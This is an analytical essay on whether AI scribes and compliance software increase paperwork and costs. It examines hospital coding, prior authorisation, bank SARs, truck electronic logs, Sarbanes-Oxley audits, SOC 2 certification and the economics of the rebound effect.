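Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for established ones. The firm did not compare these systems with others that had no scribes. The study period also begins well before scribes were common and includes the 2021 billing-rule change, which pushed billing upwards within weeks.

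Much of the rise at the six systems probably had nothing to do with scribes. In Trilliant's national figures for physician offices, the share of visits billed at level 4 for established patients rose by 6.5 points between 2018 and 2023. The comparison is rough because the national figure leaves out level 5 and the final year.

Wennberg and colleagues used claims from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of American health insurers, to study hospital admissions from April 2022 to March 2025. In the 10% of hospitals where complex coding grew fastest, the share of admissions coded as complex rose by 13.1 percentage points, to 59.8%. In the other 90%, it rose by 4.2 percentage points.

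This analysis has a comparison group, but it sorts hospitals by how fast their coding grew, not by whether they used AI. Some hospitals would have been in the top tenth for growth even if no hospital had bought AI tools.

Wennberg and colleagues' figures for one diagnosis, anaemia caused by heavy bleeding after childbirth, are more revealing. Doctors often treat this anaemia with a blood transfusion. The researchers compared hospitals where use of the diagnosis had grown by more than 30% with the rest.

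| Share of maternity admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anaemia code, fast-growing hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion, fast-growing hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Anaemia code, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

One insurer also audited maternity cases at a hospital system where the share of maternity admissions with the code had risen from 2.9% to 23.5%. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis. This is strong evidence of bad coding, but only at one extreme outlier. The auditors compared claims with patients' charts, so they couldn't tell from the audit whether software or a person had added the codes.

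In March 2026, BCBSA's *AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs* reported that about $2.3 billion nationally "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding. In September, BCBSA estimated $942 million in additional costs for its own member companies between 2023 and 2025. About 70% of that came from secondary diagnoses, according to Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026).

The September estimate apparently does compare hospitals with one another. In *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, Muoio (2026) reports that BCBSA's Razia Hashmi asked why one of two "similarly situated hospitals" with similar patients would diverge from the other. She thought "technology-enabled upcoding" (billing for more complexity than the patient had) was a more likely explanation than correct coding, though she allowed for some of both.

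But the argument that AI caused the divergence relies on timing and the lack of extra treatment. Complex coding grew while more than 60% of hospital systems were starting to use AI coding tools. To isolate the effect of AI, BCBSA would need to compare hospitals that adopted the tools with similar hospitals that did not. Luke Chalker, its head of data science, said that "multiple factors" contribute and that AI is "playing a role". The $942 million is therefore best read as an estimate of the cost of more intensive coding, with an unknown part caused by AI.

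### The hospitals' reply

Hospitals and software vendors say the old bills were too low. In their view, doctors left out real conditions because recording them took time, and AI now captures them. Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association, whose members manage hospital finances, made this case in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026). He added that doctors treat many cases of anaemia after childbirth with iron or observation, so the absence of a transfusion does not make the diagnosis wrong.

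The table partly supports this reply. The fast-growing hospitals started with about half as many anaemia diagnoses as the others, so part of the rise could be catching up. But their diagnoses kept rising after reaching the same level, and ended up 50% above it. Stack's point about iron does not rebut the audit either, because the auditors used clinical criteria instead of counting transfusions.

The best evidence for the hospitals' side comes from the stepped-wedge trial, in which professional coders found that diagnostic billing codes became significantly more accurate with the AI scribe. But the trial covered 66 outpatient practitioners, and most of the insurers' complaint concerns software that searches hospital charts for secondary diagnoses.

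The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) emphasises that patients are older and sicker, and notes that the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick a hospital's patients are, rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. This argument is partly circular, because hospitals' billed diagnoses determine the index, so more intensive coding raises it even if patients stay the same. An ageing population also affects nearly every hospital gradually, so it is a poor explanation for a sudden jump at a few of them.

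Accurate coding can raise costs without improving care. Suppose an insurer pays $90 for a level 3 visit and $120 for a level 4 visit. A clinic's new scribe documents visits more fully, and level 4 visits rise from 40 to 50 per hundred. Every bill is correct and patients receive the same care, but the insurer now pays $300 more per hundred visits. The clinic could say that it was underpaid before, and the insurer could say that it agreed to the $120 when fewer visits qualified. More accurate notes cannot settle that disagreement, since it is about the price. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the new diagnoses are legitimate, but that others raise the payment without affecting the patient's care.

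### AI on both sides

The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates health technology, argues that AI can make every step cheaper for hospitals and insurers without lowering the total cost. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026) applies this argument to billing and prior authorisation, in which an insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it.

For prior authorisation, the argument has five steps:

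1. Every insurer has its own rules. Four large American insurers require approval for more than 5,000 procedure codes between them, but only 3% of those codes need it at all four.
2. Each round of submission and review costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the doctor's office or hospital $20 to $30.
3. AI drafts the request, the medical justification and any appeal, so the doctor's side can send more of them for the same effort.
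4. The insurer's AI can sort more requests and ask more follow-up questions at little cost. "Bots don't get tired of asking questions," as one healthcare provider put it, "so my review queue keeps growing."
5. Difficult cases still need a doctor on each side to discuss them, and AI does little to make those conversations cheaper.

The total cost is the number of rounds times the cost per round, plus the price of the software. If a clinic has 1,000 requests a year that average 1.2 rounds each, and each round costs the two sides $70 combined, the rounds cost $84,000 a year. If AI halves the cost of a round but the average request now takes 2.6 rounds, the rounds cost $91,000, not including the price of the AI. When the cost per round is halved, the two sides save money only if the number of rounds less than doubles.

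The number of appeals could grow a lot. Doctors and patients appeal only 12% of the denials issued by Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of the federal programme for older Americans. If appeals took almost no time or money, they would have reason to contest many of the other 88%. Some of those extra appeals would be worthwhile, because 82% of current appeals succeed, which suggests that insurers are refusing care they should cover.

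According to the billing argument, providers have an incentive to document as much as possible, and AI lets them do so with little extra effort, so more visits qualify for higher billing levels. Insurers respond with "downcoding", in which an algorithm reduces the payment for claims that look too high. According to the AHA, some insurers do this without reading the medical documentation. The hospital then has to appeal and send in the record, and often wins. If the AHA is right, AI is making notes fuller while these insurers' first payment decisions no longer depend on them.

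Downcoding also affects practices that never used AI, which tend to be small, rural or independent. They can lose revenue without having gained any from the tools, which gives them a reason to buy the tools too. Patients pay through higher premiums and their share of each bill.

PHTI explains well how costs could rise, but it does not measure whether they have. Much of its account comes from a private workshop in January 2026 with health systems, insurers, investors, technology companies and federal agencies, several of which have money at stake. PHTI states outright that AI is increasing billing intensity, but one of its main examples is a single health system that gained $1,004 per provider per month, and that figure comes from a report on the returns from one vendor's scribe. PHTI is more careful about prior authorisation. It found no evidence that AI has lowered the average cost per claim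 after including the price of the software, and said it was too soon to tell whether savings within each organisation would outweigh that price.

Other observers' fears also go further than their evidence. Nearly 70% of the health plans in a PwC survey named AI documentation and coding among the top three trends inflating costs (Olsen, 2026, *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher*), although Fortune (2026) notes that AI is not the biggest driver of costs overall. Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal agency in charge of Medicare, expects AI to "turbocharge" billing in the short term and save money later (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

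AI may do better where it removes a round of correspondence instead of making it easier. Some newer systems check an insurer's rules during the visit, so the doctor can supply a missing test result before sending the request. In a pilot at Cleveland Clinic, the pharmacy company Optum Rx reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials for missing information. Those are the company's own figures from one pilot. The approach mainly helps with straightforward requests and does much less when a doctor and an insurer disagree about whether the patient needs the treatment.

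## What happened when compliance software spread in finance, trucking and corporate audits?

A longer note can let a hospital charge more. Banks, trucking firms and listed companies earn nothing extra from a longer report, but they have also bought software that produces required records. The results vary a lot between fields, and the quality of the evidence varies even more.

| Field | Did the records grow? | Likely main cause | Did the outcome improve? |
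| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banks' reports of suspicious activity | Yes, by about 12% in three years | Unclear | Investigators use them, but their effect on crime is unknown |
| Truck drivers' electronic logs | No, they replaced paper logs | Not applicable | Drivers kept to their hours, but small carriers' crashes did not fall |
| Audits of companies' internal controls | Yes, after 2002 | A new law | Probably at first, less clearly now |
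| Security certifications | Probably, but there is no official count | Customer demand and cheaper software | Unknown |

### Banks' suspicious activity reports

Banks, casinos and money-transfer firms file suspicious activity reports (SARs) when they suspect a customer of laundering money or committing another financial crime. They send the reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a US Treasury bureau that lets police forces, prosecutors and regulators search them.

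No bank has enough staff to look at every payment, so monitoring software screens them first. It raises an alert when payments match a rule, such as "several cash deposits just under $10,000 within a week". An analyst then looks into the customer's history and either closes the alert or writes a report. The bank normally has 30 days to file the report after it detects the suspicious facts.

Software can add reports at both stages. It flags payments that nobody would otherwise have examined, and it can make filing a report easier than closing a doubtful case. Suppose an analyst needs 40 minutes to explain why she closed an alert and 60 minutes to write a report. If a drafting tool cuts the report to 20 minutes, filing becomes quicker. Filing was already safer, because regulators punish banks much more for missing reports than for useless ones. Economists have modelled this incentive. FinCEN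 imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025 across three cases, including one against TD Bank.

Suspicious activity report filings rose from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022 to 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total but faster growth, with 4.1 million filings in calendar 2025, up 8% from the year before. Fiscal and calendar 2025 share nine months, so the different dates alone probably don't explain the gap of 700,000 reports.

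Neither count shows how much of the growth came from software, because fraud may have increased over the same years and examiners may have become more demanding. No causal study appears to separate these influences, and FinCEN's review has no figures on how many alerts the software raises.

Some reports clearly exist because of official guidance. Banks that followed FinCEN's timeline filed a first report on day 30 and, if the suspicious activity continued, another on day 150, after 90 more days of activity and 30 days to write it up. They would file three reports in a year (on days 30, 150 and 270) about one customer who kept doing the same thing.

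Reports of large cash transactions are an even clearer case of growth without help from software. Banks must file one whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash, whether or not anything looks suspicious. They filed 21.5 million in fiscal 2025. RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024) describes an investigation by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. It found that the number of cash reports had risen 62% since 2002, while the threshold had not changed since 1972. If the threshold had kept pace with inflation, it would have reached $72,880 by 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer of these reports every year since 2014. Software probably contributed mainly by making so many reports manageable.

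### Do investigators use the reports?

Law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. No equivalent figure seems to exist for suspicious activity reports (SARs), so judging their usefulness means relying on what the agencies say about their own cases.

The most detailed figures come from the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority. In fiscal 2025, 11.7% of the investigations they opened began with a report from a bank or other business. Of those, 89.3% began with a SAR, which is about one in ten of all investigations opened. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, notes that the 11.7% share has fallen for four years in a row, but it wrongly attributes the whole share to SARs.

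Reports also help with investigations that started in some other way. Tax investigators searched the database in 94% of their cases, and in 88.6% of newly opened cases the main suspect had at least one report on file. The second figure doesn't show how much the reports contribute, because two-thirds of these suspects had a cash report, which anyone who runs a busy restaurant might also have. Measuring the contribution would require knowing how often similar people who are not suspects appear in the database.

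FinCEN lists about 20,000 SARs from fiscal 2025, roughly one in 240, that named subjects of FBI investigations in five programmes, including terrorism and organised crime. The share of SARs that help somebody must be higher, because hundreds of other agencies can search the database and a report may become useful years after the bank files it. Like Anthropic's stored test transcripts, the reports can be worth keeping even if most go unread.

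In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 people who search the database, 90% said it had helped them identify new leads, though FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the results less useful. There is less objective evidence. GAO complained in 2022 that FinCEN "receives limited data from law enforcement agencies" on how they use the reports, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022). Without that data, FinCEN can't tell banks which kinds of report to stop sending. Even good data on use would not show whether the system reduces money laundering, since nobody knows how much there would be without it.

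A much smaller FinCEN programme connects records to action more directly. When criminals trick someone into sending money abroad, the Rapid Response Program asks the receiving country to freeze it. In fiscal 2025 the programme made 392 referrals, and foreign partners froze $182 million of the $363 million that victims had reported. Its task is easier because the victim already knows about the theft and can identify the payment, whereas a SAR usually describes something that may turn out to be innocent.

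### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

On October 9, 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators published joint guidance that, in the words of JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*, was meant to help banks "reduce unnecessary filings". It addressed several habits that had generated paperwork:

- Banks do not have to carry out a separate review after each SAR to see whether the activity has continued, as Forvis Mazars' *FinCEN Provides Relief on Suspicious Activity Reporting* (2025) explains. They can rely on their ordinary monitoring.
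- A cash transaction close to $10,000 does not need a SAR unless there is some sign that the customer is trying to avoid the cash report, or something else looks suspicious.
- The guidance also dealt with the practice of documenting decisions *not* to file. BRG's *FinCEN Clarifies SAR Filing Expectations* lists this among the reasons for strained compliance departments and for many reports of little investigative value.

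The guidance clarified existing rules. The law and the software stayed the same, so if banks file less as a result, at least some of their earlier filing was due to what they believed examiners wanted. The fiscal 2025 figures can't show whether filing fell, because that year ended nine days before the guidance came out.

In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) went further and proposed a rule to move banks away from "check-the-box" compliance. Banks could spend less on low-risk customers, and once a bank had properly set up its programme, regulators could take certain actions only over its most serious failures. The rule would also give banks credit for using AI effectively in monitoring, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*. It would take effect 12 months after a final rule is issued.

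However, the proposal does not change the requirements for SARs and cash reports, according to K2 Integrity's *FinCEN AML/CFT Proposed Rule*. It could reduce or increase paperwork, because banks that fear punishment less should file fewer defensive reports, while banks that buy better monitoring tools may find more to report. The STREAMLINE Act, a bill to simplify the reporting requirements, was before the Senate from October 2025 (Financial Services Perspectives, 2025).

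### Electronic logs in trucks

American truck drivers may drive at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window before they have to rest. For decades many of them recorded their hours by hand, and a driver who was running late could write down a different time. Since December 18, 2017, federal law has required most of them to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records driving time automatically. Drivers already had to keep a log, so the mandate mainly made that record harder to fake.

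The government expected the mandate to reduce the number of tired drivers and therefore accidents. In 2015 the Department of Transportation forecast that it would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to Walton College's *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) tested this in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*. They combined millions of driver inspections with all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Many large carriers had installed the devices voluntarily before the deadline, so the mandate changed much less for them and they could serve as a comparison group for small carriers and drivers who own their trucks.

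Drivers obeyed the limits on hours much more often. *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (EHS Today, 2019) reports that the most serious violations fell by about 36% soon after the mandate began and by more than 50% once the regulator enforced it strictly. But crashes did not fall among small carriers and owner-drivers, and their unsafe-driving infractions rose relative to those of large carriers, according to FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*.

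The researchers' explanation is that drivers sped up. Most earn more by covering more miles, and the device kept them from driving longer than the rules allow. Suppose a driver has a 600-mile trip, which takes ten hours at her usual 60 miles an hour. A warehouse keeps her waiting for five hours after her 14-hour window has started, which leaves nine. She could have written a later start time in a paper log and still driven at 60. With an electronic log, she has to average 67 miles an hour without a break or deliver late.

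The evidence for more speeding is stronger than the evidence for more crashes. Crashes are rare, and the data cover only about nine months under the mandate, which was strictly enforced for part of that time. Walton College's summary says the rule "may have" contributed to an overall increase. Warehouses and customers might also have adapted later, for example by loading trucks faster once drivers could no longer hide the delay. But the forecast was for a clear improvement in safety, and the carriers whose behaviour changed the most showed no sign of one.

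National crash statistics add little evidence about the mandate's effect. FreightWaves reports that fatal crashes involving large trucks per 100 million truck miles rose by 5.4% between 2016 and 2020, but that period starts before the mandate and ends in the first year of the pandemic, when traffic was far from normal.

The electronic logs were more accurate than the paper ones, inspectors read them, and drivers changed their behaviour. But the logs measured only one of the things that cause crashes. A regulator could also limit trucks' speed, but Balthrop warned in Heavy Duty Trucking that this could have side effects, such as furious motorists stuck behind two trucks on a two-lane interstate.

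### Audits of internal controls

The accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 deals with internal controls, the routines that keep a company's accounts correct, such as forbidding the person who approves a payment from also entering it in the books. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls every year, and section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to test them and give an opinion on whether they work.

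The law created the need for a lot of documentation, and companies later adopted software to cope with it. Congress has exempted many small and newly listed companies from the outside audit, which makes it possible to compare companies with and without one.

GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined 98 companies that lost their exemption from section 404(b). Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. Fees had already risen by $80,000 the year before, because some companies had their auditors start early, and they rose by another $47,000 the year after. Section 404(b) does not account for all of these increases, because companies usually lose the exemption by growing, and larger companies pay more for any audit. The fees leave out staff time. A survey by the consulting firm Protiviti put average internal costs at about $700,000 for companies with one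 location and $1.6 million for those with ten or more. Allen (2025) told Congress that the outside audit may also reduce innovation at young companies.

Sources disagree on whether these costs are still rising. Protiviti found that internal costs were roughly flat from 2016 to 2023, which it attributed to outsourcing, and audit fees in GAO's sample did not change significantly from 2019 to 2023. But at one company, the hours auditors spent testing controls grew from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and its audit fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. A member of the company's audit committee said this was out of proportion to the company's growth and blamed the demands of the body that inspects auditors. Its officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007.

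Both could be right, because inspectors can ask for more documentation even when the standard hasn't changed, just as doctors' notes grew for a decade under unchanged billing rules. But this is only one company, and presumably not a typical one.

Software has not clearly reduced the burden so far. Companies have invested heavily in automation and AI for section 404, but auditors have to test each new system in its first year, which adds work before it saves any. Protiviti expects savings as the systems mature. The best-documented reduction came earlier and had other causes. GAO found in 2013 that the cost of the outside audit had fallen since 2004 for companies of all sizes. During those years auditors gained experience, and in 2007 the authorities removed procedures they considered unnecessary.

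### Did the audits make accounts more reliable?

In their early years, the audits found problems. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, concluded in 2011 that auditors' tests had generally revealed weaknesses managers had not disclosed. Investors seem to have valued the checks. Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues (2009) found that the cost of raising equity fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points for companies that had reported weak controls and then received a clean opinion from their auditor.

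The audits are less impressive as an early warning. GAO describes a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had warned about the controls at 34% of these companies, either while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The other 66% received a favourable opinion, which the auditors revised only after the problem was public. In another study, auditors had reported serious weaknesses before 36 of 127 frauds. Warning about roughly a third of cases is much better than warning about none, but the value of the warnings also depends on how many sound companies receive them.

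Simple comparisons between exempt and audited companies can support almost any conclusion. The figures below, from an SEC analysis that GAO reproduces, show the average annual share of companies that made a major correction to their accounts from 2014 to 2016.

| Type of company | Outside audit of controls? | Major corrections per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest companies | Yes | 1.5% |
| Mid-sized companies | Yes | 2.7% |
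| Small companies | No | 2.5% |
| Newly listed growth companies | No | 4.0% |

Size and age affect the quality of a company's accounts whether or not an auditor tests the controls. It would therefore be unfair to defend the audits by comparing the first row with the last, or to oppose them by comparing the middle two rows.

A 2020 rule change offers a better test. The SEC exempted an additional group of companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue from the audit, and a 2024 working paper by McCallen and colleagues compared them with companies that still needed it. Many of the newly exempt companies dropped the audit, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the quality of their accounts or the number of weaknesses their managers reported.

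This is the strongest evidence that the outside audit now adds little for such companies. The audit may still have helped earlier, because these companies built their controls while auditors were testing them, and good routines can last for some years after the testing stops. The number of reported weaknesses is also hard to interpret, because managers may find fewer of the weaknesses that exist once auditors no longer check their work.

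Most companies don't think the audit is worth the price. The SEC estimates in *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) that fewer than 6% of exempt companies chose to have one in 2024. But companies pay the full cost while much of the benefit goes to investors, and managers with something to hide have an extra reason to decline.

The same document, published in May 2026, proposes to exempt about 1,600 more companies from the requirement. About 81% of the domestic companies that the SEC analysed would then be exempt by default, according to Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the plan in its current form. The additional companies are generally larger than those exempted in 2020, so McCallen and colleagues' result may not apply to them. The SEC argues that larger companies tend to have better controls and gain less from an outside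 test. It concedes in a footnote that their controls may be better partly because auditors have been testing them.

### Automated security certificates

Companies that store other firms' data often have to show their customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on the company's security controls. The more demanding version covers several months, during which the company has to collect evidence that it followed its policies, for example by removing former employees' accounts.

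Collecting that evidence by hand is tedious, and software from firms such as Vanta and Drata automates much of it by connecting to the company's systems. In principle, this improves security as well as saving time. If an engineer switches off two-step login in March, software that checks daily can flag it the next day, while an auditor who looks at a sample in December could easily miss it.

The market has grown quickly. *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra, puts Vanta's annual recurring revenue at about $220 million when it raised its most recent large funding round. Revenue is a poor proxy for the number of certificates, because a company that already had one may have bought the software just to renew it. Companies also buy the software because their customers demand proof of security. No causal study appears to have tested whether automating certification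 reduces breaches.

In March 2026, allegations about one start-up raised doubts about some of these certificates. Delve, which investors had valued at $300 million, sold AI software that it promised would make certification fast. An anonymous author called DeepDelver, who worked for one of Delve's clients, published an analysis of audit reports from a leaked spreadsheet. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), DeepDelver alleged that Delve's system had generated auditors' conclusions before the observation periods ended, and that reports rated controls as effective although evidence was missing. Sacra says the allegations concern 493 nearly identical reports.

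Delve denied the claims. It said that it does not issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. It also disputed supplying clients with ready-made evidence, describing the material as standard templates. In April, Delve's chief operating officer confirmed that the company and Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it, had "parted ways", according to Observatorio Global's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*. In May, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A* (2026) still described the matter as allegations of cutting corners.

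The similarity of the reports is the weaker part of the accusation. Small software companies often use the same cloud services and policies, so honest reports about them would share a lot of text. The timing is more serious, because an auditor cannot know in February that a control worked until June. Delve's answer about templates could explain a draft with the expected conclusion already filled in, as long as the auditor then checked the evidence and was willing to change the conclusion. The central factual dispute is whether the auditors did so. A customer who received only the finished report could not have known.

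## Why does cheaper paperwork often lead to more paperwork?

Clinical notes and banks' suspicious activity reports both grew while software was making them easier to produce. Truck drivers' logs did not grow when new devices began recording driving time automatically, because the law requires the same log however little effort it takes. Making paperwork easier to produce leads to more of it only where somebody wants more or nobody has a reason to limit it.

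### The rebound effect

When a car uses less fuel per mile, its owner tends to drive more and so saves less fuel than an engineer would have predicted. The rebound effect is the lost share of the saving:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ potential saving)

*The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of a new air conditioner that should use 10 kilowatt-hours less per year. If its owners respond by using one kilowatt-hour more, the rebound is 10%. A rebound above 100% means total use goes up. Economists call this backfire, or the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption.

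The main resource that goes into a record is the time it takes to write. Call this time p, and suppose that the number of records an organisation produces is proportional to p⁻ᵉ. The exponent e, which economists call an elasticity, measures how strongly people respond to a change in p. If e is 0, they write the same number of records no matter how fast they can write them. If e is 1, halving the time per record doubles the number.

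If a tool halves p, the number of records grows by a factor of 2ᵉ. Each record takes half as long to write, so total writing time changes by a factor of 2ᵉ⁻¹. The tool doesn't speed up reading, so total reading time grows by the full factor of 2ᵉ if people still read every record and the records stay the same length.

Take an office that spends 1,000 minutes a week writing records and 500 minutes reading them:

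| | Writing (minutes) | Reading (minutes) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the tool | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| After, if e = 0 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| After, if e = 0.1 | 536 | 536 | 1,072 |
| After, if e = 0.5 | 707 | 707 | 1,414 |
| After, if e = 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

(Writing and reading come out equal only because reading started at half of writing and the tool halves the writing time.)

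At e = 0.5, the writers save 293 minutes and the readers lose 207. At e = 1, the writers save nothing and the readers have twice as much to read. Readers lose time whenever e is above 0, while writers save time until it reaches 1. The office as a whole loses time once e passes about 0.6.

Someone who timed only the writers would therefore underestimate the rebound. At e = 0.5, the tool could have saved 500 minutes of writing but saves 293, a rebound of 41%. When reading time is included, the office saves only 86 of those 500 minutes, a rebound of 83%.

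AI can cut the time needed to write each record by much more than half, which makes the imbalance worse. If e is 0.5 and a record takes a tenth of the time to write, weekly writing falls to 316 minutes, but reading rises to 1,581. The total is then 1,897 minutes, up from the original 1,500. With this elasticity, total time is lowest when the tool halves the writing time per record. If the tool cuts that time to a quarter, the total returns to 1,500 minutes, and any further cut pushes it above that.

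### How strongly do people respond?

Most energy rebounds fall well short of backfire. Gillingham and colleagues selected the more reliable studies of driving and household electricity in rich countries. Most of these imply a direct rebound, meaning extra use of the same product, of 5 to 25%, with the highest estimates a little above 40%. If records behaved like household electricity, with an e of about 0.1, the office would still save about seven hours a week.

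Estimates are much larger when economists include effects on the whole economy, such as the growth that cheaper energy makes possible. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 such studies. The average rebound was 58% in the 21 that used one common type of economic model and 71% in the other 12. A few estimates exceeded 100%. The results varied so widely that the review treats the averages as a crude indicator.

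Direct rebound is the closer comparison when an office writes more of the same record. The wider kind would include a doctor who saves ten minutes on her notes and spends them on patients' messages.

The volume of records could easily respond more strongly than electricity use does, because a manager or regulator who asks for another report usually doesn't have to write it, whereas a household pays its own electricity bill. There seem to be no direct measurements of e for required records, but Epic's figures for American outpatient notes allow a rough guess. Between 2020 and 2023, the time it took to write each character fell by about 18%, while the notes got 8% longer. That implies an e of about 0.4 if nothing else affected their length. However, the billing rules changed during those years, and the calculation leaves out any change in the number of notes.

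A new product often differs from the old one in more than price, and people respond to those differences too. Gillingham and colleagues describe a field experiment in which households received more efficient washing machines. The elasticity was only 0.06, and the small increase in washing came from putting more clothes into each load, perhaps because the new machines were larger and gentler. In Mexico, households that replaced old air conditioners under a subsidy programme used more electricity afterwards, possibly because the new ones were quieter.

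A documentation template makes a note quicker to write, but it also fills the note with default text. A doctor's notes may therefore get longer even if she didn't decide to use the time saved to write more. The experiment with medical students suggests that where defaults cause the growth, a hospital can change the template without making notes slower to write.

### Rising standards

Easier production can also change how much people think is enough. In her Invention & Technology article *Less Work For Mother?*, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan made this argument about housework. American housewives spent 50 to 60 hours a week on housework in the early 20th century and still did half a century later, when they had vacuum cleaners, washing machines and refrigerators.

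Laundry took 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 hours in 1964. Washing machines had made the job much less exhausting, but families now expected cleaner clothes. Teenagers changed their underwear every day instead of every weekend, and men gave up detachable collars, so the whole shirt needed washing. By the 1980s, Cowan estimates, a housewife was washing about ten times as much laundry by weight as her mother had.

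Some of the work had also moved to people who used to delegate it, because machines had made it easy enough to do themselves. Many families that had once paid a laundress or a commercial laundry began doing their washing at home with an electric washer. Similarly, doctors began typing orders they had previously given to staff aloud.

Cowan's figures come from small and inconsistent surveys, but a later reconstruction mostly supports her for the period she emphasised. Ramey (2008), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*, used diaries that thousands of housewives had kept and adjusted the results to represent the whole country. Housewives' hours fell by only about six a week between 1900 and 1965, and changes in family size, children's ages and education could explain all of that. Some economists had put the fall at about 42 hours, but Ramey traced much of that figure to a misread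 table, which included the work of servants and other family members.

The pattern did not last. Women's housework (counting those with jobs) fell by another 12 hours a week between 1965 and 2005, while men's rose. Ramey also points out that a better machine can raise, lower or leave unchanged the hours people spend on a task, depending on how easily it can replace their labour and how much more of the product they want. Economic theory therefore never had a paradox to explain.

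Something similar seems to have happened in law. *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox* (Chang, 2026) says that when the Lexis database made it faster to search case law in 1973, lawyers searched more thoroughly instead of billing fewer hours, and clients and courts came to expect this. Chang adds that word processors made legal documents longer, but the evidence for that is thinner. It comes from a 1998 committee note on the typewriter-era limit of 50 pages for briefs in federal appeals. The committee thought computers had made the limit "virtually meaningless", which suggests that lawyers were fitting more text into 50 pages but doesn't show how much more they wrote.

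A recent study at Berkeley suggests how standards might rise with AI. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student, spent eight months observing a 200-person American technology company and interviewed more than 40 people. Ye told Laura Counts, who writes for the university's business school, that employees used AI to take on tasks that someone else would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch and in the evening and kept several pieces of work going at once, often without being asked.

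Ye described a cycle in which employees produce more, colleagues and managers get used to it, and "what was once extra effort becomes standard performance". One employee had expected to save time and work less, but reported working "the same amount or even more" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect*).

Ye and Aruna Ranganathan are still working on the study, which followed a single company, had no comparison group, and covered work in general rather than required records. Technology workers may also be unusually keen to experiment. The study is good evidence that people can respond to AI by doing more without being told to, but it doesn't show how common this is or whether it lasts after the novelty wears off.

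Higher standards are often worth having. Families wanted clean shirts, and a client benefits if her lawyer finds the case that wins the argument. Someone who counts only hours or pages would miss these benefits.

### Costs that fall on the reader

A writer has little reason to leave something out if other people do the reading. Suppose a project manager is considering an extra paragraph of background in a weekly report that goes to 20 people. Writing it would take her four minutes and save her three minutes of answering questions, so she leaves it out. Once she has software that drafts the paragraph in ten seconds, she includes it and saves nearly three minutes. Her 20 colleagues each spend 15 seconds reading it, or five minutes in total. Unless the paragraph is useful to them, the group has lost time.

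Having to spend four minutes typing had stopped her from adding text that was worth very little to her. It was a crude filter, because the typing time had nothing to do with the readers' time.

In a dispute, one side may want the other to have more to read. In the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side hands over relevant documents. Digitization could have made discovery cheaper, since digital documents are easier to search than paper, but litigators used the surge in documents to raise their opponents' costs, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They expect AI to have a similar effect, because the outcome of a case often depends on whose work is better. If both sides become twice as productive, neither gains an advantage, and each has to do more work to get the same result.

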